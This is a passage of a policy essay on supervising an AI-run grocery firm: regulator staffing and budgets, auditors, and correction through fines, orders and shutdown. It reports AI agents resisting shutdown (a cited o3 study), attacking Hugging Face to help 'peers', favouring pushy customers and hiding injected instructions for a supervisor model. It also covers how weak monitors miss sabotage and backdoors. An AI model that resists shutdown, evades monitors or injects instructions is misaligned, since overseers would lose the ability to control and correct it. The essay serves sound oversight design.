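In the July case, METR investigated seven questions it had agreed with OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The questions did not include whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR acknowledged that it had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A regulator with legal powers could choose its own questions and wouldn't need an invitation.

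The people affected should also be able to report to the regulator, since Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. A dairy that loses its contract after complaining about late payment may think it was unlucky, but if three dairies report the same thing in a month, the inspector knows which messages to read.

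## Finding the people and tools: staff, outside auditors and AI assistance

In practice, a team would do the inspector's work of staging milk shortages, comparing hashes and searching messages for a missing dairy. The team needs a security engineer to confirm which software the firm runs, and someone who understands statistics and can evaluate AI models to plan trials and recognize how little a clean result proves. A food-safety officer and an economist can recognize a bad order or a suspicious price, and a lawyer can demand the records if the firm won't hand them over.

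The table estimates the work for the example firm. The hours for messages, suppliers and prompts follow from volumes in earlier sections, and the duty desk runs 24 hours a day. The other hours are guesses.

| Work | Who does it | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Read 500 messages a day | Inspectors who know the grocery trade | 3,040 |
| Look into five dropped suppliers a day | The same inspectors | 610 |
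| Review 480 changes to standing prompts | Analyst | 1,920 |
| Run four rounds of tests | AI evaluator | 1,600 |
| Check hashes, attestation and logs | Security engineer | 1,600 |
| Test food and compare prices | Food-safety officer, economist | 1,600 |
| Demand records and prepare cases | Lawyer | 800 |
| Answer alerts at any hour | Duty officers | 8,760 |

If each employee works 1,600 hours a year, the total of 19,930 hours requires about 12.5 people. The duty desk accounts for 5.5 of them. Ten similar firms could share one desk, which would reduce the team to about 7.5 people per firm.

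The cost of supervising large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act is a guide to the cost of such work. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists the average cost in 2025, including overheads, as €126,839 for a contract employee and €237,657 for a permanent official or temporary agent. At the lower figure, 7.5 people would cost about €950,000 a year. But the Commission spent about as much on computing, databases and outside help as on staff, so a more realistic estimate is €1.9 million a year, or roughly 2% of the example firm's capital.

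The Commission had the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff on this work, covering 24 platforms and search engines, or just under six people and €1.8 million for each. The match with the estimate is partly luck, because those platforms are far larger than a grocery distributor and also undergo independent audits. The platforms pay for their own supervision through an annual fee, and an AI-run firm could do the same.

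### Staff, budgets and pay in 2026

The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, gained its powers over the developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that handles the most advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the unit at just over 40, most with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined. Even if the 36 did nothing else, they could supervise only about five firms like the example.

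The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* suggests that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people.

The Commission hopes to fill about 40 more enforcement posts in 2027 if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) asks for specialists in areas including the inner workings of models, the security of model weights, auditing and the economics of AI. Only EU citizens can apply. Contracts last one year and can be extended to a total of six, so the office will have to replace many of its examiners just as they become experienced.

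Pay is another obstacle. In April 2025, starting basic salaries in these specialists' grade ranged from €4,320 to €6,257 a month, according to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* notes that EU staff pay little tax, but technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures a year. Some candidates also took other jobs while waiting months for the Commission to decide.

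The Commission's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) does work closer to what supervising the example firm would require, because it inspects algorithms that companies already use on the public. The European Commission's *About ECAT* (2026) lists inspections, technical tests and advice on how regulators can get data securely. The Joint Research Centre advertised a job at ECAT, at €4,449 to €6,444 a month, that involved designing experiments on platforms and producing evidence for formal cases. In 2025 ECAT received €1 million from the budget for supervising platforms, enough for about eight contract employees, though its parent, the Joint Research Centre, has other funds.

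The UK's AI Security Institute has hired much faster. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay more than ordinary civil service salaries and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. But no British law gives it the AI Office's powers, so it depends on developers to give it access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models by agreement with their developers. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, no more than $10 million.

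Legal powers are useful even to a small office. Four weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent formal questions to developers about safety, security and outside evaluations of their models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. A few officials can send many letters, but checking whether the answers are true takes much longer.

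None of these bodies would normally supervise a grocer. The AI Act leaves most AI systems to national authorities unless the company that runs the system also built the model. The example firm would therefore probably be supervised by an office with fewer specialists than the one in Brussels, or by something like Delaware's committee, which has two members chosen for their AI experience.

### Legislatures, agencies and courts

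Even with more money, a government would have to decide which institution should do the work. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) compares what legislatures, agencies and courts each do well. Legislators are elected, so they have the best claim to set the aims. Agencies can specialise and act before anyone is hurt, so they should write the detailed rules. Courts can establish what happened in a particular case and decide who pays, but they normally act after the harm has occurred.

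In the milk shortage, a legislature would decide whether a distributor may send all its milk to the highest bidder. An agency would decide how to test the agents' behaviour, and a court would decide whether the firm owed money to a shop it had stopped supplying.

Scherer proposed an agency that certifies AI systems. If a certified system caused harm, its maker and operator would have only limited liability, while those behind an uncertified system would face strict liability. This gives companies a reason to seek certification without requiring it. But a certificate describes the system that the agency examined, and the example firm changes hundreds of its instructions every day. Its owners could keep the limited liability long after the certified version had been replaced.

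When Scherer was writing, hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. The EU now has a detailed AI law and an office to enforce part of it. Scherer worried that regulators might not find developers, who could be scattered around the world and needed little equipment. The leading models now come from a few companies with enormous data centres, so their developers are easy to find. Their customers are harder to find, since anyone who can rent a model can start an AI-run firm.

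The case for agencies depends heavily on expertise, much of which is now in the companies. Hadfield writes that the only people who might know how the newest models behave are largely bound to secrecy. She wants a national register of models partly so that officials who read every developer's disclosures would gradually learn the field. That seems sensible, but it is slow, and officials would learn little from the register about how grocers use the models. A regulator that needs help sooner can place its few experts inside firms, license private auditors or use AI.

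### Examiners inside the firm

Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors put some of their staff on the premises of the firms they oversee. For decades the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually two at each. The plant must give them an office and the same access as its own employees, and must not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The commission normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant they inspect.

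A resident examiner at an AI-run firm would mainly need an account that can read every message and permission, because there is no control room to walk through. The rule against warnings would need a technical equivalent. The software should hide the examiner's logins and the files she opens from the firm's agents, so they can't tell when someone is watching.

Examiners who work inside a firm can still fail to act. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, worked inside Wells Fargo while its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested. The agency's own review in 2017 found that in early 2010 examiners knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives but did not follow them up properly. The bank was not fined for the practice until 2016.

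One explanation for such failures is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. This can happen without bribery. An examiner who depends on a firm's staff for information may hesitate to annoy them, and may hope to work there later. At an AI-run firm, the examiner would have few people to befriend, but she would depend even more on the firm's agents to explain what they were doing. She could also find it harder to distrust an agent that patiently gives a good answer to every question than a manager who gets defensive.

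AI companies have promised a voluntary version of the resident examiner. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could learn things about a model that the example firm cannot tell its regulator, such as the results of the developer's internal tests. But a company that accepts evaluators voluntarily can also send them away, or limit what they may publish, as OpenAI did with METR. The regulator should ask for the right to hear from the evaluators directly, and the developer should not be able to dismiss them for what they report.

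Resident examiners are also expensive. Placing two full-time examiners at each of 1,000 AI-run firms would require 2,000 people, not counting supporting specialists. The method suits a few large developers and perhaps the largest AI-run firms.

### Licensed private auditors

Private companies could supply many more people. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each firm would have to hire one of these regulators, which could set rules, monitor the firm and penalise violations. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper or better methods, including AI tools that a government would be unlikely to build.

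Suppose the state tells grocery distributors that no more than one recalled batch in a million may reach a shop. One private regulator might send the example firm fake recall notices every week, and another might install its own software in the ordering system. The firm would choose between them on price and convenience, and the state would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients shipped too many recalled batches.

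The firm could also choose the regulator that scrutinizes it least. The state can prevent this only by measuring the results itself, which it can do for recalled batches but not for unfair treatment of small dairies that never complain. Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic when they wrote the proposal, and AI companies have an interest in who regulates them. Neither tie refutes the argument, but a legislature should want to hear it from others too.

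California legislators have considered parts of this system. SB 813, as its sponsor drafted it in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. This resembles Scherer's bargain, with private certifiers in place of the agency, and it has the same difficulty with systems that change after certification. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it did not address which firms must have an audit.

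A register of auditors could stop a disgraced auditor from quietly finding new clients. But the regulator could not tell from the register whether an auditor in good standing had done more than read the firm's own documents.

### What delegation did at Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX is the standard warning against handing a regulator's work to industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some employees of aircraft makers to approve designs on its behalf. The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. After faulty readings triggered the software, two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

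The FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA officials oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of the Boeing representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

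Defenders of delegation cite the FAA's acting head, who told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. They also note that flying became much safer during decades of delegation, and that a government-appointed expert committee concluded in 2020 that the system was sound. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own staff about the software, so keeping more work inside the agency might not have prevented the disaster.

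I find the cost argument strong but the deception argument weak, because officials who have done little of the technical work themselves are easier to deceive, as critics of delegation feared. The safety record is real evidence, but it comes from an agency that spent decades building its own knowledge before delegating so much, whereas a regulator of AI-run firms would delegate from the start.

Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but a December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and forbids companies to interfere with their work. Private AI auditors would at least start out more independent than Boeing's representatives, who were on the company's payroll. But an auditor that needs the example firm's business next year is also under pressure.

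An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter to what they report. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors routinely recorded readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

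The example firm should therefore pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the auditor and repeat some of the auditor's work. Without repeating some of it, the regulator would have no independent way to tell a good auditor from a lenient one. If 100 such firms each needed a year's work from seven people, all done by private auditors, repeating 5% of it would take 35 people, about as many as the EU's AI safety unit has.

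The repeated checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second instrument could measure the same chimney. Two honest auditors who test the firm's agents on different days may get different results because the agents' memory and instructions have changed. Both should test the same stored copy of the system, so that a disagreement points to the auditors rather than to changes in the agents.

### Using AI to check stronger AI

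AI can take over much of the reading. The example firm's 100 million words a day come to roughly 133 million tokens. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read them all for $133 a day, a job that would otherwise take more than a thousand inspectors. If the model flagged one message in 1,000, it would leave 500 a day for a person to judge. The team in the table would stay the same size, but the 500 messages it reviewed would be selected from all of the firm's traffic.

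A regulator may have a weaker model than the firm it supervises. Researchers call the problem of supervising a more capable system scalable oversight. Such supervision might be possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A weak model may not know which of 300 dairies the firm should drop, but if an agent claims that one of them delivered late six times in March, the weak model can check the delivery log.

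Some claims are too complicated to look up. In a method called debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false statements. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that software had checked against the story. An inspector could similarly require the firm's agents to cite a log entry for every claim.

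In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how quickly such methods fail as the gap in ability grows. They treated supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. In the Elo system, the weaker player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the gap in ratings. A gap of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%.

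However, a model's rating in a particular game may not match its general ability. If extra ability helps the overseer more than it helps the opponent, a weaker overseer can still do well. Engels and colleagues estimated how ratings in four games depend on general ability, then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
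|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win an argument for the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find deliberate flaws in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep control in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

These figures allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A chain makes each step easier but gives the process more chances to fail. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, all four succeed 0.9^4, or about 66%, of the time. The reported success rates fell further as the capability gap grew.

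Searching for deliberate flaws in a program is probably closest to the regulator's task, and 10% is a poor result. Repeated misconduct would give the overseer more chances to catch it, unless the overseer misses every case because it does not understand the trick. The regulator also has advantages that these games leave out, such as the bank's records and the power to run the same agent many times.

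A later test, *SHADE-Arena* (2025), had AI agents carry out an ordinary office task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. Given one record with sabotage and one without, the best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one with sabotage as more suspicious about 87% of the time. That is useful for deciding which records to read first, but far too unreliable for imposing a fine. All of these tests used models that are now old. Newer overseers should do better, but newer systems should also be better at hiding things. In the 2026 *AuditBench* tests, AI auditors found the planted aims in at most 58% of runs.

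### When the supervisor shares the firm's errors

The example firm's model tends to agree with whoever is asking. If the regulator's AI supervisor runs on the same model, it may believe an agent that writes "the owners have already approved this" for the same reason another agent would. Adding a second copy of the supervisor would hardly help. Two supervisors that each miss 10% of bad decisions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they always failed on the same cases.

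Choosing a different developer's model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, random errors would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves.

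The regulator should therefore find out which model the firm uses before choosing its own, and check again whenever the firm switches. It should use ordinary software for any job that doesn't need judgement, such as matching batch numbers, because that software won't share a language model's faults. It also has to protect its AI supervisor from instructions hidden in the material the supervisor reads. For example, an agent could hide text in a supplier's file telling the supervisor to ignore the next ten messages. The supervisor should therefore have no power to change the log, close a case or contact the firm.

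The inspector could test the AI supervisor by slipping 100 made-up messages about forbidden acts into the copy of the traffic that it reads. If it catches 90, its true detection rate for such messages is probably between about 83% and 95%. People who know the grocery trade should write the messages without help from the supervisor's own model, which would tend to invent the kinds of misconduct it can already recognise.

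## Correcting or stopping the firm

The inspector has shown that the example firm's agents give more milk to shops that send insistent emails. The regulator can now fine the firm, impose a constraint on it, or order it to change what its agents pursue. If the fault is serious enough, the regulator can suspend or dissolve the firm.

Rewriting the top-level goal would do little here, because "maximise long-run profit within the law" contains no instruction to favour insistent shops. A constraint would work sooner, such as using ordinary software to divide scarce milk in proportion to each shop's usual order, without reading the emails. But the same learned objective might then affect refunds or prices, so the regulator also needs an order that changes how the agents behave, and a way to check that it worked. US authorities have tried this with Meta's housing advertisements and RealPage's rent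 software.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's software decides which Facebook users see each advertisement. In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that the software violated the Fair Housing Act by relying partly on characteristics such as race and sex to deliver housing ads. Meta settled within a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. It paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the most the act then allowed and about as much as Meta's revenue for half a minute. It also agreed to build a system to make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it.

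The settlement measures the gap between those audiences as a "variance". If women receive 50% of all the ads shown to eligible users but 60% of the views of one housing ad, men receive 40% of that ad's views instead of 50%. The variance is half the sum of the two differences, or (10 + 10) / 2 = 10%.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives the targets the two sides agreed on in January 2023. By the end of that year, among housing ads with more than 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance by sex of at most 10%, and 81.0% had to have a variance by estimated race of at most 10%.

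Meta kept its existing method of choosing audiences and added a correction. Ads compete in an automatic auction each time a user could be shown an ad, and the new system raises or lowers a housing ad's bid to shift the mix of people who see it.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, checked the results with the Justice Department's consent. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that in the last four months of 2023, 94.8% of ads met the limit for sex and 82.3% met it for estimated race. These figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. The review was still useful because Guidehouse's questions led Meta to discover that more than a quarter of its audience samples contained fewer users than it had requested. Guidehouse concluded that the problem was too small to change the result.

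Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) then tested the system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched the correction on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the target mix from the corrected ads, which may make the correction look somewhat better than it is. The corrected ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12.0% more.

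The targets Meta must meet count views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also count a tiny ad and a huge one equally, so Meta could meet them while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta exploited this. The targets also don't stop Meta from closing a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in every group. When the researchers divided an ad's budget between groups instead, they reached more people in each group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

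Even so, the targets seem to have mattered. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which it had no binding targets. In a small test with one ad, the variance for those categories stayed above 10%, close to its level without correction.

### RealPage's rent software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the U.S. Justice Department sued it, alleging that the software used competing landlords' private data and had features that held rents up. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would bar the software from using other landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, apart from a narrow exception for buildings with little history of their own. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old and didn't come from current leases, and it would have to retrain any model that broke this rule.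 The company would have 180 days to make most of these changes.

The judgment also changes how the software adjusts recommended rents. For example, if a landlord lets the recommended rent rise by up to 5% in a day, the software must also let it fall by up to 5%.

All of these rules concern what goes into the software and how it works, and the judgment contains no numerical test of the resulting rents. The Justice Department selects a monitor, paid by RealPage, to check compliance for three years. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the code and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models. That is much better access than Guidehouse had, but the monitor's reports are confidential, so renters may never learn what they contain.

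A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no penalty (Real Estate News, 2025, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*) and admitted no wrongdoing. Renters got more from their private lawsuits, which settled for about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*).

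Critics quoted by Common Dreams called the federal deal with RealPage a sham because, they said, fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. Experiments by Fish and colleagues support their worry, since the pricing agents kept prices high while seeing only each other's prices. RealPage could follow every rule about data and still recommend rents above the competitive level. But a court would struggle to determine the competitive rent for a flat, whereas an engineer can check whether a data set is 12 months old.

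### An order for the example firm

Meta's order set a result and let the company choose how to reach it, while RealPage's regulated the method without requiring a particular result. The example firm's regulator needs to do both. It could order that, in a shortage, insistent shops receive a share of their usual order no more than five percentage points above the share similar polite shops receive (an invented limit).

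The lessons from Meta suggest three additions. The regulator should weight the test by the amount of milk, so that the firm can't comply for a thousand corner shops while ignoring the order for its biggest customers. The firm should also have to deliver all the milk it has, because otherwise it could treat everyone equally by giving everyone less. And the inspector should measure the result through her own test shops instead of adding up the firm's totals.

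The software that divides the milk should be installed first. Meta had about 18 months between the settlement and the deadline for its full targets, and the example firm would make about 550 million decisions in that time.

### Fines the firm can't pay

The regulator can use fines to deter the firm from breaking the rules. Suppose a violation gains the firm G, the regulator detects it with probability p, and the fine is F. The expected fine is pF, which must exceed G to make the violation unprofitable, so F must exceed G / p.

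Suppose the example firm could gain $20 million by relabelling old stock, and the regulator has a 5% chance of catching it. To deter the firm, the fine would have to exceed $20 million / 0.05 = $400 million. But the firm has only $100 million, so it can't lose more than that. A fine of $100 million would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 20%.

The table applies the same formula to other chances of detection. Two of them come from the earlier example, in which agents leave 20 messages about something forbidden. Both are based on the assumption that finding one message is enough to prove the case.

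| Chance of detection | How the regulator might get there | Fine must exceed | Can the example firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Reading 500 random messages | About $1 billion | No |
| 5% | Assumed above | $400 million | No |
| 20% | Better targeting | $100 million | Only by losing everything |
| 79% | Reading 500 well-chosen messages | About $25 million | Yes |

The firm may also have less to lose by the time the regulator acts. If the owners have withdrawn $60 million, the remaining $40 million deters the relabelling only if the chance of detection exceeds 50%.

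Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a contaminated shipment would do $500 million of damage, and extra safety checks costing $3 million a year would cut the yearly chance of such a shipment from 2% to 1%. The checks prevent $5 million of expected damage a year, so they are worth their cost. But the example firm can lose only $100 million, so the checks save it just $1 million a year, and it will skip them if it maximises profit.

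A capital requirement makes the firm keep more money at risk. At a 5% chance of detection, the example firm would need more than $400 million, at least $300 million above what it has. If the extra $300 million costs 5% a year more to raise than it earns while the firm holds it (an invented rate), the requirement would cost $15 million a year. The earlier estimate for supervising the firm was about €1.9 million a year, so money spent on detection would probably deter more. Capital requirements also keep out small firms that would have behaved well.

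Insurance is cheaper because many firms share the risk. An insurer that covered the whole $500 million would expect to pay out $10 million a year without the safety checks and $5 million with them. If the insurer can see whether the firm does the checks and sets its price accordingly, the firm saves $5 million in premiums by spending $3 million on checks. If the insurer can't see this, the price is the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to do the checks than without insurance. Compulsory insurance, which Armour and Eidenmüller favour for self-driving companies, therefore works only if insurers can inspect the agents about as well as a regulator can. In many places insurers can't cover fines, so insurance mainly protects the victims.

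The Delaware General Assembly's draft law on AI companies requires each company to have enough capital for its business and to hold at least a minimum amount, set by the Secretary of State, in cash or similar assets. A company can't pay its owner if the payment would leave it short of the capital it needs. The draft permits insurance but doesn't require it.

One clause requires the owner to add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the clause would oblige the owner to provide at least the missing $300 million if the example firm were fined $400 million. But another clause says that the company's debts are solely its own. A court would have to reconcile the two, and its ruling would determine whether large fines deter anyone.

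Large companies can pay large penalties and stay in business. Meta, for example, can afford its August 2026 settlement over teenagers' safety. Protiviti (2026) puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, along with ten years of product changes that independent auditors will check.

### Fines the agents ignore

A fine that the firm can afford deters it only if its agents take the fine into account. The example firm's warehouse agents have targets for margin and spoiled stock. Relabelling improves both figures, while the fine comes out of a company account that their targets don't cover. The owners could fix this by counting fines against the agents responsible when measuring their performance.

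The inspector can test whether the fine for relabelling deters the warehouse agents. She gives copies of the agents a notice that the fine has risen from $1 million to $100 million, then offers them a chance to relabel. If they do it as often as before, the fine isn't deterring them.

An agent that does respond to fines may treat them purely as a cost, and it will then break the law whenever the fine is low enough. For anything that could make people ill, software that blocks the act is safer than a fine. Some learned objectives may also have nothing to do with money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face joined partly to help their "peers", and a fine on OpenAI would have given them no obvious reason to stop.

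### Whether someone must be punishable

Harari wants every company to have someone who can be jailed, while Milei thinks fines, seizure and dissolution are enough. A Mint columnist who sides with Harari argues that the people who run a company keep it in check because they fear disgrace, bankruptcy and prison.

His main example is the British East India Company, which won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. It raised the land tax from about a tenth of a farmer's earnings to nearly half, and kept collecting it during a famine that killed an estimated 10 million people. In his account, Britain brought the company under control by targeting the men who ran it. Parliament questioned Robert Clive about his fortune, and Warren Hastings faced an impeachment trial that lasted seven years.

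The example doesn't support his case very well. Parliament never punished Clive, and it acquitted Hastings. The British state ended the company's rule in India in 1858 by taking away its powers, which is closer to Milei's remedy than to Harari's.

Harari's better argument is that a fine can't take more than a firm has, so a firm with $100 million can't lose $400 million. The threat of prison still deters people who expect to profit from the firm's crimes and whom fines can't reach, which no capital requirement does.

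It is hard to decide which person to hold responsible. An owner who gave the agents a lawful goal and never saw the message about relabelling may have had no chance to stop the relabelling. If the law punishes a human for everything the agents do, firms will hire someone to take the blame who has little power to prevent anything. The columnist would place responsibility on whoever built or deployed the AI, but at the example firm those are two different companies, and it may be that neither knew about the relabelling.

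Delaware's draft tries to make the company itself easier to punish. Many offences require proof that someone knew a fact or intended a result, which is hard to show about a set of model weights. The draft presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended every act it took or told someone else to take, and any consequence that an "ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably have foreseen. If the example firm's agents relabelled old stock and people fell ill, a court wouldn't have to look through the agents' reasoning for an intent to deceive.

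These presumptions don't give courts a human to punish. They apply to the agent, and the presumption about knowledge also applies to the company, but none applies to the owner. The owner is liable for wilful lawbreaking, which includes conduct the owner should have known was unlawful. But Delaware's trial requires each company's owner to be a legal entity, such as another company, so a court couldn't jail the owner either. Prosecutors would have to look for the people behind the owner.

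A workable compromise is to punish a named person for failing to do things within her power. At the example firm, the person responsible for the risk plan could face prosecution if she gave the regulator a false declaration, raised a spending limit without recording why, or failed to stop the agents when ordered to. She would not be criminally liable merely because one of a million daily decisions went wrong.

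### Switching the agents off

If correction fails, the regulator may have to suspend the firm. Delaware's draft lets the administrator suspend the company immediately or order it dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has acted unlawfully or is about to. The grounds also include anything "harmful to the interests" of the state or its residents. The owner can appeal only to the committee, whose chair may also be the administrator. This procedure is fast enough for an AI-run firm, but a permanent regime that could close established businesses would need an independent court to review the decision soon afterwards.

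The owner also has to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent, but an oath doesn't show that it can. The safest method is to cut off what the agents need from outside, by having the developer stop running the model for them, the hosting company disable their servers and the bank refuse their payments.

None of this requires the agents to cooperate. Mint cites a 2025 study of OpenAI's o3 model, which interfered with the commands meant to switch it off in 79 out of 100 trials. In a few cases it did this despite a plain instruction to let the shutdown happen. That model is now old, and the study doesn't show how often a grocer's agents would resist, but a regulator's ability to correct or stop the firm shouldn't depend on knowing that.

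The firm should practise by stopping the agents at one warehouse. The inspector can then ask the bank and the suppliers whether they received anything from those agents after the stop. Speed also matters, because the whole firm makes about 3,500 decisions in five minutes. Often the regulator will need to stop only some agents. If the fault is in how the firm sells milk, for example, the agents that buy bread can keep working.

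After the company is dissolved, its owner could register a new one the next day and run the same agents, because their prompts, memory and tools are files. A dissolution order should also forbid the owner from reusing the faulty parts. There is a precedent for ordering a company to give up software. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete models it had built with customers' photos without proper consent. The regulator should keep its own sealed copy of the agents' files and logs, since victims may sue for years afterwards.

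### Contracts, deliveries and the next manager

If the example firm stops on a Monday morning, its suppliers will keep sending 100,000 units of milk a day, worth $190,000, and nobody will tell the lorry drivers where to take it. Shops and hospitals won't receive the deliveries they have contracts for.

Delaware's draft deals with part of this. A company must warn its business partners that the trial is temporary and could end early. Its owner must explain in the application how it would meet the company's obligations after a suspension, or transfer them to someone else. A dissolved company may keep trading for as long as it reasonably needs to "maximize the value" of its assets. That rule protects creditors, but a hospital that buys milk from the company needs the deliveries even if they leave less money for creditors.

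The draft is weakest on who runs a company after it loses its AI manager. The owner must appoint a new one within 30 days and run everything itself until then. At one minute per decision, the example firm would need about 2,100 people, which its owner doesn't have. After 30 days without an AI manager, the state or a creditor can ask a court to dissolve the company. The owner is therefore under pressure to appoint a replacement quickly, and the draft doesn't require it to be a different model from the one that caused the trouble.

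For the first few days, the firm could make far fewer decisions by having ordinary software repeat last week's orders and deliveries while people deal with the exceptions. If there were 1,000 exceptions a day and each took six minutes, about 13 people could handle them. Some food would spoil, and the method would fail in a real milk shortage, but most shops would get roughly what they needed.

A longer suspension requires a replacement manager. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court appointed administrators, who used government money to keep supplying about 1.5 million households until a rival took over the customers a year later. Bulb's administrators could rely on its employees, who knew how the company worked, but an AI-run firm might have no such employees, only the agents the administrator was appointed to replace.

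The firm should keep written procedures that a person can follow, a contract with a company that can supply staff at short notice, and a second set of agents on another developer's model. It should run one warehouse on these backups for a day each year to find out what fails. The regulator should require this before the firm becomes the main supplier to any hospital. If a hospital has nowhere else to buy milk, the regulator will hesitate to stop the firm, and agents that calculate the firm's risks could reasonably assume that the regulator won't carry out a threat to suspend it.
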